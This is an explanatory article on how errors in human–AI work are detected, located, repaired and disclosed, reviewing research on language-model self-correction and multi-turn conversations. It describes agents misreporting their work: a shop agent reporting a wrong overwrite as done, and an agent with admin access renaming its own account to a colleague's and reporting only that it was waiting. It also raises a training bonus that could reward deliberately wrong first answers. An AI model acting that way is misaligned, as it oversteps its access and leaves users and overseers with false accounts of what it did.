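# Who Notices and Repairs the Errors in Human–AI Work

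## What error recovery is, and what it means to carry the burden of it

Error recovery means noticing a mistake, finding the step that caused it, repairing its effects and finishing the task. In human–AI work, an agent often makes the mistakes. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running commands, editing files or writing to a database. Recovery can fall to the model, other software, a person or nobody.

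Suppose a customer tells a shop that she has moved. The shop's agent searches the customer database for her name, finds two records, picks the wrong one and overwrites a stranger's address with hers. The database returns a success message, and the agent tells her the change is done.

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and the person most likely to do it is the customer, when a stranger's parcel arrives at her door. Localization means finding the step that went wrong, and probably falls to an employee who reads the agent's log and sees that the search returned two names. Correction means restoring the stranger's old address, which the database may no longer hold, and forwarding the parcel. Disclosure means telling the people affected that an error happened. The original task then remains to be done, because the customer's own record still shows her old address. Each job can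 fall to a different party, and doing one well does not guarantee that anyone does the next.

Records of real agents show that one of these jobs can be done without the others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using the full trajectory (the step-by-step record) of each run. In 68 of them, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the old one. Locating the error's origin was hard for people too. In 37 of the 88 runs where human labellers had marked the decisive mistake, the study placed the origin earlier.

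Two things limit these figures. The sample contains only failures, so by design it leaves out runs in which an agent caught its error and went on to succeed. A language model annotated the runs, and there was no human check of its records beyond the comparison with those existing labels.

### Announced and silent errors

The success message makes the address mistake hard to catch. The mistake is a silent error, which looks like success, rather than an announced error, which produces a failure message or some other visible sign. If the database had replied that the record was locked, the agent would have had a message to react to.

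Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted explicit errors and plausible wrong values in the tools that agents were using. Three faults produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, and a call rejected for an unknown argument. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item. According to Wang and colleagues' account of the results, agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials and plausible wrong values in 59%.

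Researchers define "silent" errors differently. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, counts tool outputs that are valid in form but wrong in content and that raise no exception. It excludes failures that come only from the agent's own reasoning or memory. The address mistake would not qualify under that definition, since the database did exactly what the agent asked. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) considers the whole chain from agent to tool, because the tool alone is not always to blame. This broader definition is more useful for studying recovery, because the customer is equally unaware of the error whether the agent or the tool caused it. The same paper calls for warning both agents and users when an interaction crosses a known limit of reliability, which would turn some silent errors into announced ones.

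### How people repair a conversation

People in conversation also make mistakes constantly and fix most of them within seconds. The classic description is *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977), which is based on recordings of ordinary talk. It uses "repair" for any handling of trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, including cases with no error to correct, such as searching for a forgotten name.

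They found that starting a repair and completing it are separate acts that different people can do. The speaker gets the first chances, during the sentence and just after it. Listeners usually wait until the sentence is over, and often a moment longer, which gives the speaker another chance. When listeners do step in, they mostly point out the problem and leave the speaker to fix it. In one recording, a man mentions a "waider over there", his companion repeats "Wait-er?", and the man says "Waitress, sorry." The companion evidently had the right word but did not supply it. In error-recovery terms, the listener detected and localized the error, and the speaker corrected it.

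"Preference" here is a technical term for how the turns are organized, not for what anyone wants. The paper calls self-correction "vastly more common" than correction by others, but gives no count. It also notes an exception, which it says rests on passing observation and a little recorded data. Adults correct children outright, and the same may hold for anyone "not-yet-competent" in some domain. The paper treats such correction as a stage on the way to competence, which it takes to include monitoring and correcting oneself.

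Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain why speakers tend to repair their own errors by the effort it saves. Conversation depends on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that the participants share and know they share. To add to it, a speaker says something and the listener gives evidence of having understood, until both believe they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. They argue that people try to minimize the work they do together, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. Self-repair usually takes less of this work, because a listener who makes the repair needs extra turns and then still has to get the speaker to accept it.

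Errors also need to be repaired quickly because "faults tend to snowball", and a failure to understand one utterance is likely to undermine the next. How hard a repair is also depends on the medium. In letters and e-mail, where a reply may come days later, it is much harder for the other person to make the repair, so writers take more care before sending.

Neither paper is about machines, but each describes something that the shop's customer lacks. A listener can ask about a problem only if she notices it, and a message saying that the change is done gives the customer no sign of one. Asking also works only if the speaker can understand the hint and fix the problem, and whether a language model can do that has to be tested. Clark and Brennan's principle concerns the total effort, so it does not settle how two parties divide that effort when one of them is a program.

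### Who carries the burden

The repair burden is each party's share of the recovery work, measured in effort, time and attention. In *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) make this division central to a framework for working with language models and distinguish three structures of interaction.

| Structure | Typical tasks | Shared understanding | Who repairs |
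|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot assistance | Summaries, rewriting, boilerplate | Low, mostly implicit | The person, after the output |
| Weak collaboration | Iterative drafting, debugging | Partial | Mainly the person |
| Grounded collaboration | Staged reasoning, structured review | More explicit, open to inspection | Both, with less repair overall |

In weak collaboration, the person refines prompts, adds context and asks for revisions, so the exchange looks like teamwork, but the person also has to work out what went wrong, reconstruct the missing assumptions and steer the system back. A long conversation is therefore poor evidence of partnership, because the person may have spent it repairing errors. In grounded collaboration, the system helps to expose assumptions and misunderstandings, though the person may still make the final decisions. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how teams try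 to achieve this by narrowing the task, asking the model to restate what it has understood, and building in explicit ways to revise or roll back.

The framework comes from 16 interviews with designers, developers and applied AI practitioners at large technology organizations. The interviews are a reasonable basis for naming the patterns, but they cannot show how common each one is. The claim that grounded collaboration reduces repair is based on practitioners' accounts, since nobody timed the work. The framework also treats detecting and correcting a misunderstanding as one burden, although in the shop one person would detect it and another would correct it.

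In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive 14 principles from a review of 106 papers. One principle, "Support Shared Repair", is that neither the agent nor the user should carry the full burden of repair. They say it is based mainly on a single chatbot study, which they describe as comparing repair by the agent, by the user and by both. They report that users liked the shared approach most and having to adapt themselves least.

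Foosherian, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2022) addressed a narrower question in the original study, *Break, Repair, Learn, Break Less*. They showed 26 factory workers screenshots of conversations in which a chatbot failed to understand a worker's phrasing. In every conversation, the chatbot then offered two likely meanings and the worker picked the right one, which resolved the misunderstanding. The conversations differed in who would learn the other's phrasing afterwards to prevent the same breakdown: the chatbot, the worker, or both.

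The estimated preference for shared learning over learning by the user was 61.3%, and for learning by the chatbot over learning by the user 60.7%. Shared learning and learning by the chatbot were effectively tied, at 50.6% to 49.4%. Among 26 people, 61% is about 16 against 10, a split that chance produces fairly often. The paper nevertheless reports all three comparisons, including the tie, as highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with the sample size. But when workers cited efficiency as a reason for choosing between shared learning and learning by the user, they had mostly chosen learning by the user (77.8%).

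The study gives weak evidence that workers would rather not do all the adapting themselves. Shared repair may still be a good principle, but the study did not test who should notice or fix an error. The workers judged pictures of conversations and did not have to repair anything.

### What recovery does to long tasks

How much recovery matters depends on the length of the task. Suppose that an agent makes an error on each step with probability *e*, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of getting through *n* steps is then

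(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that comes to about 37%. Now suppose that a share *r* of the errors is recovered before doing any harm. A step leaves lasting damage only if an error occurs and recovery fails, which has probability *e*(1 − *r*), so the chance of success becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

If *r* is 80%, the damage rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and success over 100 steps rises to about 82%, even though the agent makes as many errors per step as before. Recovering half of the errors would give a success rate of 61%, and recovering 95% of them would give 95%.

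An error that nobody notices rarely gets repaired, so the detection rate also roughly caps *r* in the formula. The detection rates for the planted tool faults were 91% for announced errors and 59% for silent ones. On the generous assumption that every flagged error is then repaired, an agent that makes one error per hundred steps would finish about 91% of its 100-step tasks if all errors were announced, and about 66% if all were silent.

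The assumptions are strong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding a "useful null model" that the evidence has not confirmed as a law. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula but shows that the accuracy of real models changes from step to step. One reason is that earlier errors make later ones more likely. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites a test on chains of software bugs in which agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. On the other hand, many errors are harmless, and a parcel with a misspelt street name may still be delivered.

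Wang and colleagues drop the assumption that an error is either fixed at once or fatal. In their model, an error puts the agent in a contaminated state, and on each later step it may recover, fail for good, or stay contaminated. They set the chance of an error at 3% per step and the chance that a contaminated agent fails at 5% per step. Raising the chance of recovery from zero to 25% per step then lifts survival over 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they agree with the simpler formula. With a 25% chance of recovery per step, five in six errors end in recovery, and the formula gives 61% survival for *e* = 3% and *r* = 5/6.

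First-pass accuracy, the usual score for such systems, measures little of this. It is the share of tasks whose first result is correct, so it leaves out any recovery that comes later, when a user objects and the model fixes its answer. Recovery during the run does affect the score, but the score can't distinguish it from making fewer errors. An agent that errs on one step in a hundred and recovers four errors in five has the same damage rate, 0.2%, as an agent that errs on one step in five hundred and recovers none. Both finish 82% of their 100-step tasks. If the first agent lost the error messages it relies on and recovered nothing, it would finish only 37%, while the second would still finish 82%. Telling them apart takes a different experiment, such as starting an agent just after a known mistake and watching what it does.

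### Four questions for every case

For any error in human–AI work, then, we can ask who noticed it, who repaired it, who was told, and what harm it did. Wang and colleagues describe one run that went unusually badly. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question to somebody else and waited. Nobody noticed or repaired the error. The agent kept reporting that it was waiting for a reply, so anyone following along would have learned of the delay but not the error. The agent spent 81 turns waiting, and after 22 minutes it had done none of the task and its account still had the wrong name.

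## Asking a model to correct its own answer

Repair would take people the least effort if they left all of it to the model that made the error. A person or a program would prompt the model to check its answer, and the model would return a better one. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no new information, such as a test result, a search result or a hint that something is wrong. They mostly study it on maths problems and quiz questions, where a program can mark the answers and fixing an error only means changing text. An agent that had already overwritten a stranger's address would also have to restore the address.

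### The first gains and where they came from

Two methods made self-correction popular in 2023. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, then criticizes and rewrites it over several rounds. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, the model writes itself a note about what went wrong and then tries again. Both teams reported better results.

In some of the early experiments, including part of the Reflexion work, the program running the loop knew the correct answer. It checked each attempt and stopped as soon as the model got it right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran the loop with this stopping rule and without it. Two of their tests were GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice quiz. These are the percentages of right answers:

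| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, with the stopping rule | One round, without it | Two rounds, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The stopping rule keeps every right answer and gives the model another try at every wrong one, so the score can't fall, and even guessing would raise it. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random pick from the options it had not yet tried, up to twice, it would have corrected half of its errors and scored about 88%. With self-criticism, it scored 89.7%.

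Self-Refine had a different problem, a weak first prompt. One of its tests asked for text that included a set of given concepts, but the later request for feedback described the task more fully than the first prompt did. Madaan and colleagues reported that revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and the revised answers scored 75.1.

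Two rounds of self-correction also take five model calls instead of one. The same money could pay for several independent answers and a majority vote. On GSM8K, a majority vote among nine GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2%, while a debate among three copies of the model, which also used nine responses, scored 83.0%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, went through the literature up to May 2024 looking for flaws like these. In their view, a fair test has to start from the best first answer the system can give. A method that searches the web only when revising fails this test, since the model could have searched before answering. By that standard, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone gets models to correct themselves on general tasks. They found three conditions under which self-correction does work:

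- The model gets reliable external feedback, for example from running its code.
- Developers have fine-tuned it for correction on a large amount of data.
- The task happens to suit checking, for example because the answer splits into parts that the model can verify one at a time.

Reflexion's coding and game experiments used real feedback from a code interpreter or the game, while its question-answering experiment used the correct answers. According to the survey, the bottleneck in self-correction is generating the feedback, which in error-recovery terms is detection and localization.

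### What a second look can gain and lose

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that makes sense of these results. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it ruins. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

The formula for long tasks included *r* but not *h*, because it assumed that checking never breaks anything. The stopping rule in the early experiments also effectively set *h* to zero. Without the rule, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell by 38 points in the first round, so the model must have changed about half of its right answers to wrong ones.

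The more accurate a model's first answers are, the fewer right answers revision can ruin before it lowers accuracy overall. Suppose revision corrects 30% of wrong answers. A model that starts at 60% accuracy then improves if revision ruins fewer than 20% of its right answers, while for a model that starts at 95% the limit is about 1.6%.

Llama-3.1-70B became less accurate when it revised its answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Revision corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers, or 35%, and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But because it started with 2,921 right answers, it lost 159 of them, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on up to three tasks each, and always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-task combinations.

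One remedy is to have other software decide which answers the model should revise. When Qwen2.5-7B revised all its answers on BoolQ, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3%. When a small classifier chose which answers to send back, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence, accuracy rose to 86.0% instead. The classifier does the noticing in this setup, and the model does the repair. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the test questions were kept out of the tuning.

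### The same error under another name

A model that doesn't correct its own error may be unable to, or it may have the ability and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these possibilities by inserting the same error either in the user's message, which the model then answers, or at the start of the model's own reply, which it then continues. The errors range from "1 + 1 is 3" to faulty solutions of multi-step maths problems.

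Tsui then compares how often the model still reaches the right final answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

On maths word problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was the user's and 1.9% when the error was its own. Its blind spot, the proportional drop from the first rate to the second, is 1 − 1.9/65.2 = 97.1%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model.

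The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when a model corrects few errors anywhere. On a harder set of maths errors, the same Llama model corrected 18.1% when they appeared outside its own answer and 2.0% when they appeared in it, which is a blind spot of 88.9%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the word problems, average accuracy after the model's own error rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% for the user's errors. The word contains no information about the maths, so the models must already have been able to correct these errors. But it does hint at an error, and every case in this benchmark contains one. The experiment therefore measures *r* but not *h*, and doesn't show how many right answers the models would change to wrong ones after the same word.

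Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. He counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" in the example answers that developers use for fine-tuning. In five ordinary datasets, the median example had none, presumably because people prefer polished answers. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two cut its blind spot by 76%. Part of that reduction reflects lower accuracy on the user's errors, which fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on the word problems, but most of it is real improvement, because accuracy on the model's own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

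It is much less clear how much of this applies to errors that models make by themselves. Tsui took natural errors by a few 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. They had the ability to correct that share but hadn't used it. The rest may well be errors that the models couldn't fix. A planted error is often easy to catch because the model would never have made it.

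Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, changed only the role label, which chat software attaches to each stretch of text to mark whether it comes from the user, a tool, a memory store or the model. In one condition, the researchers planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning and asked the model to audit it. In the other conditions, they also repeated the claim, byte for byte, under a label for a source outside the model. A second model judged whether the reply explicitly rejected the claim.

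On ordering puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the claim in none of 30 trials when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 28 of 30 when a user message repeated it. The best label significantly raised the rejection rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points. In a control experiment, repeating the claim under the model's own label raised the rate by only 6.7 points, so repetition alone does not explain the effect.

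The samples are small, and the team kept only tasks on which the model had left the claim uncorrected without an audit. More importantly, the audit hardly improved final answers, because the models had often worked out the right result without correcting the wrong claim in their reasoning. So this experiment is mainly about whether models disclose an error, whereas Tsui's models did not repair the error until something triggered a correction. The difference may come from the set-up, since Chen and colleagues planted an intermediate step and asked for an audit, while Tsui's models had to carry on without any request to check. A silent repair is still a problem for a person who reads the reasoning, because nothing marks the 96 as wrong.

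In both experiments, the researchers knew where the error was because they had put it there, but a model checking its own work has to find the error first. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studied four small open models and concluded that they fail mainly at monitoring their reasoning while they write it. Even with the error located for them, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so they also lacked the ability to solve many of them. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models locate their errors better when they reason in separate, marked steps, and that larger models do this better than smaller ones.

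### Training a model to check itself

If the training data lacks examples of checking, adding them may not be enough. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first trained models on examples of successful corrections, which mostly failed. The models learned to fix the errors in the examples but not the errors they made after training. They also learned to repeat their first answer rather than risk changing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, led to the same habit. A model can earn the full reward by getting its first answer right and leaving it alone, so this training does little to teach revision.

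Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalizes the model for changing how it writes the first one, so that revising is the only way to earn more. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer).

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With α = 2, for example, the second answer earns 3 points for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one and 0 for staying wrong, and loses 2 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. First answers improved during training, although such a bonus might have trained the model to get them wrong and then correct them.

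On 500 maths problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when asked to correct itself. After training with SCoRe, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. The effect of revision therefore improved by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. Almost all of this improvement came from leaving right answers alone, as the share of all problems that the model changed from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. The share it changed from wrong to right grew only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On programming tasks, a related model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, learned to repair more wrong answers, and that share rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. Both stages of training contributed to the gain on maths, which was 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

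Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, do much of this checking and repair in their first answer, without a second prompt. Tsui found little or no blind spot in them, and links this to training that rewards correct final answers and lets the model make and fix errors on the way. One of them, QwQ-32B, began with "Wait" in 72.5% of cases after a planted error in a word problem. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 rejected the wrong claim every time, whatever the label, though they ran only 57 trials.

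### How much of the gain is repair

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a model that already checks its work has less to gain from being asked to check it again. The paper compares 11 correction methods on CorrectBench, a benchmark with about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, since it comes mainly from DeepSeek-V3, which the paper counts as a reasoning model and Tsui does not. QwQ-32B, which both count as a reasoning model, improved on most of the datasets.

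CorrectBench gives firmer support to the point about external feedback. Reflexion without tools lost between 10 and 19 points on five of six datasets, but with tools it gained on all six. In the same benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested on three hard datasets with a method in which it asks itself checking questions. It corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right answers wrong. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if a model's first answers are right less than about 84% of the time.

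The largest gains look suspicious, however. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the models averaged 18.6% before correction and 31.3% after. GPQA normally offers four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The models' lower starting score suggests the marking program couldn't read many of their first answers.

*The Calibration Floor* (2026) shows how a change in answer format can pass for self-correction. It measures the change in accuracy over all questions, then over only those where the grading program could read both the first and revised answers. Revision seemed to add 27.5 points to the score of Hy3, a frontier model, on MMLU, a broad knowledge quiz. But on the questions with two readable answers, about half the total, the model had not changed any answers. The gain came from writing answers in the expected format. These frontier results are exploratory, and the data are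 incomplete for some cases, but the same thing probably happened elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B made the largest gain on GSM8K that Zhang highlights, from 17.4% to 43.0%, but Tie and colleagues report 81.6% for the same model's first answers on a sample from the same test.

### Do stronger models correct fewer of their errors?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tests separately whether models can detect, locate and correct their errors. Three models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and Li studied the solutions they got wrong. Li reports that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors, and calls this the "accuracy–correction paradox".

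| Model | First accuracy | Errors | Errors it recognized | Errors it repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 5 (17%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 43 (29%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 45 (27%) |

Li's explanation is that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. They misread the problem or reason wrongly, while weak models make arithmetic mistakes, which are easy to fix on a second look. The idea is plausible, and *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier models, already cites it as a finding.

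The data do not support it well. The strongest model, DeepSeek, made only 30 errors, and if it had repaired eight instead of five, it would have matched GPT-3.5's repair rate. The confidence intervals overlap widely. The error types are also doubtful, because each model classified its own errors. The shares reported for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) can't be based on all 30 errors, and they would fit a sample as small as nine.

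Even if Li's error labels are correct, they don't fit the explanation. By those labels, 63% of Claude 3 Haiku's errors were deep, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's, so Haiku should have repaired fewer, but it repaired slightly more.

Zhang's study allows another check. It gives full counts for six cases, which form three pairs of models on the same task.

| Task | Less accurate model | Errors repaired | More accurate model | Errors repaired |
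|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Olmo-3.1-32B (85.8%) | 20.7% | Llama-3.1-70B (89.3%) | 35.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B (17.4%) | 35.0% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (79.5%) | 48.1% |
| Corr2Cause (causal reasoning) | Phi-4-reasoning-plus (64.2%) | 26.5% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (66.6%) | 40.1% |

In all three pairs, the more accurate model repaired the larger share, which is the opposite of the paradox and enough to show that the paradox is not general. But Zhang chose the three pairs as illustrations, and they don't establish the opposite rule, especially given the formatting doubts about Llama-3.1-8B. Neither study tests the explanation directly by giving a strong and a weak model the same wrong solutions to repair.

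Li's study still shows that a model can correct errors it doesn't recognize. Haiku recognized 10% of its errors and repaired 29%, so it must have fixed many of them by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5's 82% detection rate is harder to interpret, because Li showed the models only wrong solutions at this stage, and a model that calls everything wrong would score 100%. Pointing the model to the step it had named as faulty lowered repairs for GPT-3.5 (from 45 to 26) and Haiku (from 43 to 19), probably because the models often named the wrong step. Li writes that such hints hurt all three models, but in the paper's table DeepSeek's repairs rise from five to eight.

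### Second answers from people and from newer models

In one direct comparison, people were better than language models at correcting their own answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, had non-expert annotators and five language models answer the same questions, then showed each their own answer and let them change it. On four-option maths questions, the annotators' average score rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. Four of the models stayed level or lost up to 1.4 points, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, went from 94.8% to 95.3%. When the task was to guess a film review's star rating, the annotators improved and every model got worse. The models changed their answers more often than people did, and about as many of those changes hurt as helped. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern.

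Tao and colleagues argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer, because the answer contains no new information. That can't be the whole explanation, since the annotators got no new information either and still improved. DeepSeek-R1's gain on the maths questions was small for a simpler reason as well, since it already scored 94.8% and had only about 37 errors left to repair.

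Other evidence on reasoning models is similar but no stronger. In Zhang's study, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 of its 1,319 answers on GSM8K and changed 31 from right to wrong. About half of its first attempts hit a limit of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) before it had finished reasoning, so the test is weak evidence of how well it corrects itself when given enough room. GPT-5.2 is the newest closed model in any of these experiments, and by late 2026 it was no longer among the most capable models.

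There is better evidence for giving a model outside help. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares self-correction without help to correction with external or stronger feedback on arithmetic, common-sense, planning and coding tasks. Unaided correction often lowered the score, while outside feedback raised it in every case listed. However, some of those cases used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so the score could not have fallen.

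## Conversations in which the request arrives in pieces

A model that rereads its own answer gets no new information, but in a conversation the user's next message can show that the answer was wrong. A reasonable guess after the second message may conflict with the fourth, which then gives the model the information it needs to correct the guess. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models make these corrections by giving 15 models the same tasks either in one message or spread over several, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

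### Cutting up a request

The tasks come from existing tests. One is a maths problem about Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. A language model split each task into single facts and reworded them as things a user might type. Slightly shortened, Jay's problem becomes:

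1. How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He's trying to get to 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A model that answers "three hours" after the fourth message is correct given the messages so far. The fifth message changes the answer to five hours, because it adds that Jay loses eight snowballs an hour, which leaves him with a net gain of 12 an hour.

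The first piece always states the goal, and the others make sense in any order. The researchers reviewed and edited every set of pieces by hand, which left 627 tasks of six kinds.

In most of the conversations, another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It reveals at most one piece of the request per message and picks the one that best fits the exchange, so a model that asks a good question usually gets the answer. Its prompt describes the user as "inherently lazy". Nobody tells the model under test that more information is coming. Whenever that model gives a full answer, an automatic marker scores it, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. A request split into five pieces therefore allows up to five attempts, and only the best answer counts.

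There are two controls. In one, the model gets the original task in a single message. In the other, it gets all the pieces in a single message, as a list. If the rewording had lost information, scores would fall there too, but they averaged 95.1% of the original. GPT-4.1's results are typical:

| Task | Original task | All pieces at once | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
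| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower when the request arrived one piece per message than when models received the original task. This is a relative drop, so a score of 50 would become about 30. The score fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task.

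In a smaller test, two models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and their scores did not fall. A new sentence doesn't make the translation of an earlier one wrong, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes Jay's whole answer.

### Aptitude and unreliability

The team ran every conversation ten times, because a model's replies vary from run to run. For one task with scores *S*₁ to *S*ₙ between 0 and 100, they define three measures:

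- average performance *P* = (*S*₁ + … + *S*ₙ) ÷ *n*
- aptitude *A* = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability *U* = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

They then average each measure over the tasks. The paper illustrates the difference with ten tasks, each run ten times. When the model receives each task whole, it completes nine in every run and always fails the tenth, so *P* = 90, *A* = 90 and *U* = 0. When the tasks arrive in pieces, *P* drops to 60. If the model now always completes six tasks and always fails the other four, then *A* = 60 and *U* = 0, and it has lost ability. If it instead completes each of the original nine in six or seven runs out of ten, then *A* = 90 and *U* = 90, and it has kept its ability but become unreliable.

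The real results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models in the test, aptitude fell from 83 to 71 and unreliability rose from 13 to 50.

Some of this split comes from the definitions. On a task with only right and wrong answers, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100, so a model that went from ten successes to three on every task would show no loss of aptitude. The small drop in aptitude therefore means that a model can usually still produce a right answer in some runs, which makes it worth trying again, even though its typical answer may be much worse.

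### How an early guess survives

Laban and colleagues print one conversation in full, in which a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. Without asking which pastries Andrew has, the model invents four kinds, starting with a chocolate croissant, and calculates the calories for each. The user mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls, which the model adds to the list as a fifth kind, and 300 mini blueberry muffins, which it adds as a sixth. When the user then explains that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, the model recalculates the calories for the croissant it invented.

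The last two messages give the calories of a normal roll and a normal muffin. The model correctly gets 40,000 for the rolls and then 45,000 for the muffins, but it gives 45,000 as its answer instead of adding the two to get 85,000.

The model makes an assumption, builds a full answer on it too early, and then edits that answer instead of starting from what the user has said. The averages fit this pattern. On maths and Python tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. (On the other tasks, models nearly always answered at once.) Later answers were also longer, and even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than those written from a single message, perhaps because they kept parts of earlier attempts.

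These are correlations, and the tasks on which a model answers early may also be harder. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the cause directly by changing the conversation history, using the same 627 tasks with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again. This raised scores by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average, although about a third of the conversations had gone clearly worse than the single-message version.

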